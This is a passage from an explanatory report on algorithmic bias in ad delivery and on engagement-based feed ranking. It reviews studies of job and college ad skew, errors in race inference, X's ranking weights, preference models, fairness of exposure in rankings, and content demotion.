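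A paired-ad audit also can't detect a skew that both ads share. If LinkedIn had shown the Nvidia and Netflix jobs to audiences that were each 80% male, the test would have found no difference. There is no sign that this happened. In the run with published counts, women made up about 53% of each engineering ad's viewers of known gender, and about 53% of the names on the uploaded list. But pairing similar jobs to control for qualifications also hides any bias that affects a whole occupation. Pairing different jobs, such as lumber and supermarket work, can reveal such a bias, but the platform can then argue that the skew reflects differences in qualifications.

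The LinkedIn ads covered three kinds of job in one state, and the researchers tested only for skew by gender. LinkedIn may also have changed its system since February 2021. The result is best read as a failure to find a particular kind of skew, and the researchers describe it in much the same way.

### Colleges instead of employers

The same three researchers later applied the method to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, pairing for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. For-profit colleges have also been accused of disproportionately targeting racial minorities, so a system trained on past behaviour might have learned to associate them with Black users.

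| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

All six colleges admitted at least about half of their applicants and offered part-time degrees online, so school grades and distance should have had little effect on who could enrol. The researchers built lists of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white North Carolina voters from separate groups of media markets, and ran each pair of ads twice, swapping the markets the second time. Each ad had a budget of $50, ran for 24 hours on Meta and showed a campus or logo under a standard headline. This time the researchers counted people reached instead of impressions, which reduces the problem of repeated showings.

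The for-profit college's ad reached a larger proportion of Black users in all six runs, and the gap was significant in five. The exception was one of the two runs comparing American InterContinental and Fort Hays. The threshold for significance was 1.64, lower than the job study's 1.96, because the researchers had predicted the direction of the skew and tested only for a gap in that direction.

Running six tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm, so they also applied Holm's correction. Without it, a result counts if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and lowers that limit to 5% ÷ 6, or about 0.8%, for the strongest, 5% ÷ 5, or 1%, for the next, and so on until one fails. The same five results passed.

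The researchers then replaced the neutral pictures with ads the colleges had used. The for-profit colleges' ads more often showed Black faces and the public colleges' ads more often showed white ones, so the researchers chose examples that fitted this pattern. The gap between Strayer and Colorado State was 7 percentage points in one run with neutral pictures and 11 points in one with the colleges' own ads. The two runs used different voter lists, and chance could explain a 4-point change if the samples were near the study's minimum of 1,500 people per ad. But the gap widened for all three pairs and was now statistically significant for each. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the race of the person pictured affects who sees an ad.

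A final set of runs used ads made by DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. Black users made up 52% of the people who saw DeVry's ad and 44% of those who saw Colorado State's. All three private universities' ads had a larger share of Black viewers than the public colleges' ads, and two of the gaps were significant. Because these ads included faces, the runs can't separate the effect of the university from the effect of the picture.

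Being shown more ads can be a disadvantage here. The paper cites evidence that students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Showing these colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users could therefore steer them to a worse option, whereas the harm in the sawmill example came from not seeing the ad.

Colleges are harder to match than delivery jobs. Strayer and Colorado State both admit nearly everyone who applies, but they differ in academic standing and reputation, and a Black user may be more likely to know someone who went to Strayer. The researchers could not eliminate such effects, but they tried to limit them by avoiding elite colleges and advertising in a state where none of the six colleges is based. As with the job ads, the evidence against a difference in qualification is stronger than the evidence against a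 difference in interest. Meta's system for adjusting delivery would not have reduced the skew, because it does not cover education.

### Inferring race from a location or a name

Every result in the education study depends on inferring race from location. The limits of this method became clear when the researchers repeated the study using Florida and North Carolina instead of groups of media markets. Black users made up about 52% of the people who saw one for-profit college's ad. When the researchers swapped the states they had drawn Black and white voters from, the figure rose to about 70%. They suspected that people in the two states use the platform differently, but only Meta could check this. The comparison between paired ads is more reliable than either figure because the same difference between states affects both ads.

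The method also requires data on race, which only a few US states record in their public voter files. Elsewhere, auditors have to estimate race, commonly with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and where they live to give a probability for each racial group. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines how errors in these estimates affect a paired-ad audit.

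The errors can be large. The researchers applied BISG to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew, assigning a race whenever its probability passed 50%. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black. If an auditor used these labels to build a list meant to be half Black and half white, it would be about a third Black and two thirds white.

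Under the researchers' assumptions, such errors can hide real skew but don't create false alarms. If the platform has no skew, the wrong labels affect both ads equally, so the expected difference stays at zero. If it does have a skew, the wrong labels make it look smaller.

In one worked example, two ads target an audience of 30,000. One ad is neutral, and the other reaches Black people at 87% of the normal rate and white people at 113%. With correct information about race, the neutral ad reaches 975 people of each race, while the other reaches 848 Black and 1,102 white people. The Black share of people reached is 6.5 points lower for the second ad, which gives a Z of 4.07, well above the significance threshold of 1.64.

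With the inferred labels, the second ad appears to reach 976 Black people, almost exactly as many as the neutral ad, but only 422 of them are Black. Another 521 are white people mislabelled as Black, whom the platform favoured, and they offset the Black people it passed over. The measured gap falls to about 2 points and Z to 1.39, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that there was no significant skew.

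Imana and colleagues also devised a correction. An auditor first estimates the error rates from a voter file in which race is known. The platform then reports how many people an ad reached in each labelled group. These counts give two equations, which the auditor solves for the normal rate of delivery and the strength of the skew, and then uses to estimate how many Black and white people saw the ad. In the example, the correction restores a gap of about 6 points and a Z of 3.73.

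The correction matters most for small audits. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, of whom about 650 saw each ad, an uncorrected test missed true gaps of roughly 4 to 13 points that a test with correct labels would have caught. The 7-point gap between Strayer and Colorado State falls within that range. With an audience of 150,000, the uncorrected test missed only gaps of about 3 points or less. Auditors can also make fewer errors by labelling only people whose race BISG estimates with at least 90% probability, but this excludes everyone with a less distinctive name and address, so they need a longer list to begin with.

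The reassurance about false alarms depends on the researchers' assumptions that the platform responds to people's true race and that BISG's errors are unrelated to how it treats them. The people BISG labels most confidently may differ from the rest of their group, for example by living in more segregated neighbourhoods. If the platform also treats those people more distinctively, an audit based on inferred race could overstate the skew. Imana and colleagues left that possibility to future research, and they tested the correction on simulated ads, not live ones. They cite earlier research on Uber users in which inferred race understated some disparities and overstated others, but still helped show which group was worse off.

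## Ranking feeds by engagement as a stand-in for value

A platform that shows a lumber job ad mostly to men can say that it chose the audience by predicted interest. Feeds use predicted interest to choose almost everything they show. An advertiser who asks for conversions has told the platform what result to look for, but someone who opens a feed asks for nothing in particular, so the platform has to guess what would be worth showing.

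Nobody can directly observe how much a post is worth to users, authors or society. A user may want news of friends, an explanation of a local strike or ten pleasant minutes of distraction, but the platform has no record of which post served which purpose. Authors want to reach people who would care about their posts, but they can't find out how the people who never saw a post would have reacted. A society may want citizens who are well informed and can tolerate one another, but the effect of a single post on either goal is too small to measure. Platforms therefore use engagement, meaning clicks, replies and viewing time, as a proxy for value and design feeds to maximize it.

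### The weights X published

X scores each post with a weighted sum of predicted reactions, including predicted viewing time in seconds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on X's system, counts about sixty terms in this sum. The company sets the weights, which reflect its judgement of what each reaction is worth.

X withheld the weights in 2025 but published working values on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a Russian news article. In that version a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while a "not interested" click counted −43.2 and a report −234. The large negative weights partly offset how rare these reactions are, but a one-in-100,000 chance of a report still lowers the score by only about 0.002.

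In the invented example below, post A is a provocative opinion and post B is a friend's holiday photo. The example uses the August weights and leaves out X's other adjustments.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score at −43.2 | Score at −55.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3% | 0.25% | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| B | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.053 | 0.047 |

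At first A ranks higher, because its replies add more to its score than B's likes add to B's. Changing the "not interested" weight from −43.2 to −55.72 puts B ahead, even though the viewer and the predictions are the same.

The penalty's weight did change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the X user Peter Mick, shows it growing in steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in late 2026, and lists the current weight of a like as 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling all of them would leave the order the same. The penalty has shrunk relative to a like, from about 86 likes to 79, but has grown relative to a reply between people who follow each other, which has stayed at 20 points. The weights also changed in 2023, when Twitter revised the file that contained them soon after publishing an earlier formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter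 Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted.

Publication doesn't prove that the live system uses these values. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in July 2026 that the company would invite outside reviewers to compare the live system with the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that the August release also included a tool that lets people who post regularly download a file listing any labels X has applied to their account or posts.

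Some of those labels suggest that X does not treat all engagement as a sign of value. According to Mick, X labels posts that appear to fish for replies and, by its own description, gives them no credit for predicted replies. One switch for this rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was live. X has also written a "negativity" rule, currently switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes.

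### When people choose what they don't want

Such rules treat the symptom in particular kinds of post. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that the difficulty is more basic. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

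Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one that a person reports a stated preference. Kleinberg and colleagues explain how revealed preferences can mislead, using a model that splits the user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to stay by weighing the benefit of staying against the value of doing something else. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

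A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is still interested, each item gives it an average value v and costs it W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, its interest continues with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once its interest is exhausted, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps reaching for the next item, which happens each time with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives:

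length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table shows some cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
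| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits sees the same rise from 10 items to 14 whether the user's benefit has risen to 7 or fallen to 1. If it keeps making the content more moreish, visits will keep getting longer, which will look like steady success, until the user gets nothing out of them and quits.

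Moreish content can benefit the user in the model. Suppose that v also rises by 0.4 per unit of p, because gripping posts tend to be more enjoyable. The user's benefit then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5 and a visit lasts 11 items. But visits are longest, at nearly 19 items, when p is about 0.9, and by then the benefit has fallen to zero. Longer visits go with greater benefit only up to a point, and the platform can't tell from the length of visits when the benefit starts to fall.

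Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy. A non-profit feed with no ads would make the same mistake if it learned from behaviour alone, and so would a browser plug-in that reordered posts on the user's behalf. Posts that users would value on reflection, but that don't make them keep scrolling, would rank too low. The model also leaves out effects on authors and society, so a feed could maximize every user's benefit as the model defines it and still be bad for both.

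It is a theory, so it doesn't measure how much of any real feed is chips. It assumes that users can estimate on average what a visit is worth to them, and that items are drawn at random from an unchanging supply. Its weakest assumption may be that people's reflective preferences are always right. Someone who says in a survey that they want more foreign news and then watches football highlights may be giving in to impulse, or may have given the survey answer they thought respectable.

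### Asking users about each tweet

To test whether people's behaviour diverges from their considered preferences, researchers have to ask them about the posts they are shown. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

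Milli and colleagues reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. The engagement-based tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

Participants preferred the engagement-based tweets overall, but only by 0.06. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Political tweets are therefore the clearest case in this study of content that keeps users on the platform even though they say they don't want it.

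Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative feed. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own.

Partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built this way would be more pleasant, but it would also hide much of what opponents say.

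That drawback may not be inherent in ranking by stated preference. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half the tweets in the pool, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. They also cite earlier work on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group, whereas in their study it increased the share from people's own political group.

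The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past most of them. The study recorded their reaction to each tweet at one moment, so it can't show whether their views of opponents changed for any length of time.

### What gains reach and what loses it

Twitter's own researchers had access to a much larger experiment. When the company introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one, and this group came to include nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) compared how widely tweets by elected legislators spread with and without the ranking. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

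Canada had one of the largest gaps between parties. Conservative legislators' tweets gained 167% in reach compared with the chronological timeline, while Liberal legislators' tweets gained 43%. The ranking therefore didn't suppress the Liberals in absolute terms. But a timeline has a limited number of places, so other authors must have lost reach, and they can't be identified by comparing parties. Twitter has since replaced this ranking system under different ownership.

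In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the losses as well as the gains. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. Some participants also installed a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in both feeds, showing what each would have seen under the other setting.

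News organizations had the largest drop, from 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one, a fall of 58%. Liberal and conservative outlets lost about the same proportion, so political slant does not explain the drop. In the algorithmic feed, posts by political activists appeared 27% more often and entertainment posts 21% more often. Conservative posts overall appeared about 20% more often, and liberal posts 3% more often.

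The algorithmic feed also favored popular posts. Its median post had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Part of that difference may be circular, because posts that the algorithm shows widely have more chances to collect likes. Even so, someone who relied on the algorithmic feed would seldom have seen a post that few people had noticed. X's current code makes some allowance for this. According to Mick, it can try out new posts by accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers on strangers, at around the sixteenth place in the feed.

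Whether the algorithm demoted news also depends on what its feed is compared with. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and news organizations may post more than most people's friends do. If so, the algorithm may have partly corrected an excess of news. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) adds some support. The study switched 243 users between the two feeds in late 2023 and found less news in the algorithmic one, but that news was less extreme and slightly more reliable.

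### From the feed to people's opinions

About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using the chronological feed. Those whom the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed changed some of their political views. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

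Switching people in the other direction, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, had no detectable effect on their politics. Experiments that turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no detectable effect.

The accounts people follow may explain this. Users newly exposed to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of users who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. This figure comes from a small subsample, but if it is roughly right, a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a world without ranking, because earlier ranking has already influenced whom people follow. Studies that use chronological feeds as a baseline,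 including Milli and colleagues', may then understate the algorithm's effects.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who had not. The effects didn't depend on the background characteristics that predict this choice, but Gauthier and colleagues couldn't rule out differences in personality. The shift in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one thing in users' feeds, whereas turning an algorithm on or off changes thousands at once. Their browser extension intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 US users in the summer of 2024, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least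 four of these attitudes counted as hostile and initially made up about 11% of what participants saw.

After three days without changes, the extension reordered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved an average of 85 hostile posts per user per day (median 22) far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to such posts by 91%. In a separate experiment, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds it left unchanged.

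People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards than their control group, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American public feeling. The true effect of the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference had gone by the final survey.

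When there were fewer hostile posts, the researchers found no significant loss of likes, reposts or time spent on X. The estimates leaned towards slightly less activity, so a larger study might detect a small drop. Hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts attracted more than non-political ones. A system that maximizes engagement could therefore spread hostility as a by-product of favouring political posts.

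This experiment is the most direct test here of leaving things out, although the hostile posts were still available to anyone who scrolled far enough. Three quarters of all participants, including the control groups, said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. The people who wrote the posts had even less chance of noticing. Replacing engagement with a social goal makes the value judgement easier to see, but somebody still has to make it when choosing the criteria. One criterion, opposition to bipartisanship, also covers ordinary political argument, although a post had to meet three more to be pushed down.

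More recent findings on X agree with those of Milli and colleagues. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* on research published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that X favours posts that provoke anger, with a greater effect on Democrats. A news summary that LampLighter (2026) posted in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More* describes an algorithm that learns what people hate and shows them more of it. A count of replies does not distinguish angry replies from delighted ones.

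### The case for engagement, and the alternatives

Even so, a platform that ignored behaviour would know much less about its users. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement tracks benefit well when content has little appeal to the impulsive self, which may be true of much of what people read online. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the engagement-based tweets once non-political ones were included. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who moved to the algorithmic feed were less likely to reduce their use of X than those who stayed on the chronological one. They could have liked the algorithmic feed better or found it harder to stop using. Some engagement signals are also stated preferences, such as a click on "not interested", which X weights far more heavily than a like.

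Stated preferences are scarcer because most users rarely answer surveys or press such buttons. A platform that wanted to rank by them would have to train a model on the few users who do and predict everyone else's answers. It would then be maximizing a predicted survey answer, which is also a proxy for value. This proxy would probably be better for political posts, but people can misjudge what they will value, and Milli and colleagues' simulation suggests that many would ask not to hear from their political opponents. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend a more modest use of stated preferences. Even a small amount of this data could help a platform identify which kinds of content are moreish, so that it doesn't treat long visits to them as reliable evidence of value.

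A chronological feed avoids prediction but is still a ranking choice. It favors authors who post often and when their followers are awake, and it may bury even an important morning post by evening. It also leaves out everyone the user doesn't already follow, which can exclude a new author without followers more completely than a low score would.

Users could also set the weights themselves. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced in September 2026. It lets people inspect and change how it ranks posts. This would suit people who know what they want and are willing to spend time on it, but it is unclear how many would do so. In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds, and 76% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were on the default.

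## Harm to people who are not reached and people who are not shown

A poor ranking choice can keep a viewer from learning of something useful and keep the person offering it from being seen, but often only one of them loses. If a search lists a good carpenter on its fifth page, the homeowner hires another good carpenter and is no worse off, but the carpenter on the fifth page loses the work. If a platform shows a job ad to few of the women in a region, the employer may still fill the post with a competent man, and only the women lose. The customer is satisfied in both cases, so the platform has little commercial reason to notice the loss.

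### Spanish speakers and food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps low-income Americans buy food, but many people who qualify never enrol. GetCalFresh, a website run by the non-profit Code for America, offers a simpler version of California's application in English and Spanish and reaches users mainly through online ads. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) examines the site's Google Search ads in San Diego County, where 23% of adults below the poverty line speak mainly Spanish at home. Under Google's default budget allocation, Spanish speakers submitted only about 7% of the applications that came through the ads.

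In autumn 2020 the researchers ran separate English and Spanish campaigns, alternating them in four-hour blocks so that they would not bid against each other. When Google's software was set to maximize applications, each application from the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much on average as one from the English campaign. When it was set to a target cost per application, the ratio was 1.4. The researchers couldn't establish why, but fewer people may search for food stamps in Spanish, or Google may score the quality of Spanish ads less accurately. Whatever the cause, software that maximizes applications per dollar will favour English speakers.

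GetCalFresh spent about $400 a day on these ads. The table shows what that money would buy at the higher of the two cost gaps. The first and last rows are the researchers' estimates, and the middle rows interpolate between them, as the researchers did.

| Budget for Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants per day | Spanish-speaking applicants per day | Total | Spanish-speaking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
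| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

A fixed budget can't reach everyone. Matching the 23% would bring in about four more Spanish speakers a day but about twelve fewer English speakers, who also need help buying food.

Koenecke and colleagues asked 1,532 Americans to make choices like these. At the higher cost gap, they estimate that 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would choose the allocation with the most applications. The rest would give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers. But when asked to choose between helping one Spanish speaker and helping six English speakers, most respondents chose the six. People can therefore accept an omission in a single case but find it unfair as a pattern. GetCalFresh later shifted its budget so that the Spanish-speaking share roughly matched that of the population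 in poverty.

The ads probably did not cause the whole gap between 7% and 23%. The 23% is based on the language people speak at home and the 7% on the language they chose for the form, so a bilingual applicant who used the English form counts as an English speaker. Some eligible immigrants also avoid SNAP because they fear it could affect their status.

### Why the loss rarely produces a complaint

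A Spanish speaker who isn't shown the GetCalFresh ad sees an ordinary page of search results. To complain, she would have to know that the service exists, that Google showed the ad to other people, and that her language was part of the reason she didn't see it. If a friend tells her about the service, she can apply, and she is unlikely to wonder why she hadn't seen an ad. If she hears of a job after the deadline, she has lost the chance to apply, but she still can't tell why she wasn't shown an ad for it. A missing ad looks the same whether the advertiser ran out of money, a rival bid more, or the software predicted that she wouldn't click.

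Even full access to the platform's records might not help her. Skew lowers the chance that a person will see an ad, so she could rarely prove that she would have seen it otherwise. The loss is much easier to establish for a group. GetCalFresh could detect it because its form asks every applicant to choose a language and it wanted a fair share of Spanish speakers. An advertiser that only wanted the most applications for its money would have had no reason to check for it.

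### Small differences in relevance, large differences in exposure

People whom a system ranks are more likely to notice the harm, since a carpenter can search for herself and find her name on the fifth page. But she can't easily judge whether she deserves a higher place. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) shows how small the difference in relevance may be between the top and bottom of a list. In its example, a website ranks six software engineers for employers. A relevance of 0.82 means that 82% of the employers who run the search would find that candidate relevant.

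They define a candidate's exposure by position, using a standard formula for how attention falls off down a list:

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + position)

The first place gets 1/log₂(2) = 1, and the third gets 1/log₂(4) = 0.5.

| Position | Candidate | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
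| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is about 0.71 and the women's about 0.39, or 45% less, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. (The paper gives the shortfall as 30%, which does not follow from its formula. It also prints slightly different versions of the relevance scores, and the ones above reproduce its results.) Singh and Joachims note that even the 0.03 difference could arise because 3% of the employers are biased against women.

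Sorting by relevance serves employers best, so any other order has a cost. Singh and Joachims work out that cost for three definitions of fairness:

- **Equal exposure.** Both groups get the same average exposure, here 0.55.
- **Exposure in proportion to relevance.** The men get 0.56 and the women 0.54, because their average relevance is 0.81 and 0.78.
- **Clicks in proportion to relevance.** An employer clicks on a candidate only after noticing the candidate and finding them relevant. More relevant candidates therefore already get more clicks for the same exposure, and in this example the rule comes out close to equal exposure.

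The paper names the second and third rules after the legal doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact, but the rules are mathematical conditions, and meeting them would not show that a ranking is lawful.

No fixed order of these six candidates gives the two groups equal exposure, so Singh and Joachims calculate how often each candidate should appear in each position. The website then picks an order at random, with probabilities that produce those frequencies. One employer may see a woman first and another a man. To measure the loss in ranking quality, they multiply each candidate's relevance by that candidate's exposure and add up the results. Equal exposure lowers the total by 0.4%, from 2.647 to 2.636.

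The loss is small because the candidates are so similar. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still put them near the top half the time, and the total would fall by about a fifth. The proportional rule would avoid that, but it can't always be met. With three candidates in each group, one group can get at most 1.8 times the other's exposure, so no ranking can satisfy the rule when one group is three times as relevant.

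### Taking turns

Rules for groups can leave individuals no better off. In the example, the lowest-ranked man may still get much less exposure than the highest-ranked man, who is barely more relevant. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) applies the proportional rule to individuals and to many rankings instead of one. Each person's total attention should be proportional to their total relevance, so someone who gets too little in one ranking can move up in the next. The paper measures unfairness by adding up the gaps between each person's share of attention and share of relevance.

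If 100 people are equally relevant and the first one listed gets all the attention, a fixed order gives it to the same person every time, and the unfairness grows by the same amount with every search. If they take turns being first, the unfairness returns to zero after every 100 searches, and searchers lose nothing because all 100 suit them equally well. When relevance differs, taking turns sometimes puts a less relevant person first, so Biega and colleagues let the platform limit how much quality any ranking may lose.

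"Equity of Attention" tested its reranking method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. Many listings had nearly the same rating, so much of the reshuffling made the results only slightly less relevant. But Geneva had 1,728 listings, and when only the top place received attention, unfairness came close to zero only about once every 1,728 searches. A busy site might handle that many searches quickly, but a specialist who appears in a few searches a month could wait years for her turn at the top.

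Both papers calculate attention instead of observing it. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) points out that an eye-catching item can draw more attention than its position predicts. Singh and Joachims also assume that exposure largely determines an applicant's chance of an interview, and the Airbnb test did not measure bookings.

### Demotion

The women in the example lose exposure as a side effect of sorting, but platforms also reduce the visibility of some items on purpose. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, calls this "reduction" and argues that it is a form of content moderation, although recommendation engineers may carry it out instead of moderators. The platform can drop an item from the pool of candidates, keep it but lower its score, or do either for only some viewers. The item stays online, and anyone who looks for it can find it.

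Several companies have acknowledged making some content harder to find. In January 2019 YouTube said that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, promoted phony miracle cures, or claimed the earth is flat. Facebook published a long list of what it demotes, including clickbait and unoriginal content. Reddit "quarantines" some forums, which keeps their posts off the front page and out of search results for people who haven't subscribed. Tumblr once let users tag posts "#porn" but showed no results to anyone who searched for the tag. Google has delisted or downranked sites that infringe copyright since at least 2012, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026).

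Critics call demotion without notice "shadow banning". In its most extreme form, which *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) calls a ghost ban, only the author can see the post. The same paper cites research that found TikTok suppressing LGBTQ+ hashtags in more than eight languages. This is harder to justify than YouTube's treatment of miracle cures, because the hashtags identify a subject and the people who discuss it and involve no falsehood or danger.

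Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued in 2018 that changing the rules to ban posts that come close to breaking them would not work. He said that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to the line, wherever it is, so a stricter rule would only move the problem. Facebook meant to remove the incentive to write such posts by demoting them. It also argued that it owes people a higher standard for what it recommends than for what they have chosen to follow.

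Gillespie doubts Zuckerberg's theory and reports other reasons from informal conversations with platform employees. Demotion provokes fewer accusations of censorship than deletion. It also lets a company act against material that is hard to define or changes quickly. Gillespie adds that the company can keep earning money from people who seek the material out.

Demoting content can clearly reduce how often people see it. YouTube reported that US views of videos it had demoted fell by an average of 70% when counting only views from recommendations of channels people didn't subscribe to, though outsiders can't check this because YouTube decides which videos count. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports firmer evidence from two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 members.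 In the first, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, by which time many people had read them, and views fell by 12%. In the second, software scored posts as soon as members wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial changed how much members visited, read or posted, or how often they posted offensive material.

These results count against the hope that hiding offensive posts makes other people join in more. They are less relevant to Zuckerberg's argument, because the trials hid posts only from randomly chosen users, and the people who wrote them could still reach everyone else. A Facebook study that Grüning and Katsaros cite looked at authors instead. Deleting a comment and notifying its author made that person less likely to post similar comments, but hiding a comment, which gives an unaware author no reason to write differently, had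 no significant effect.

### The threat of invisibility

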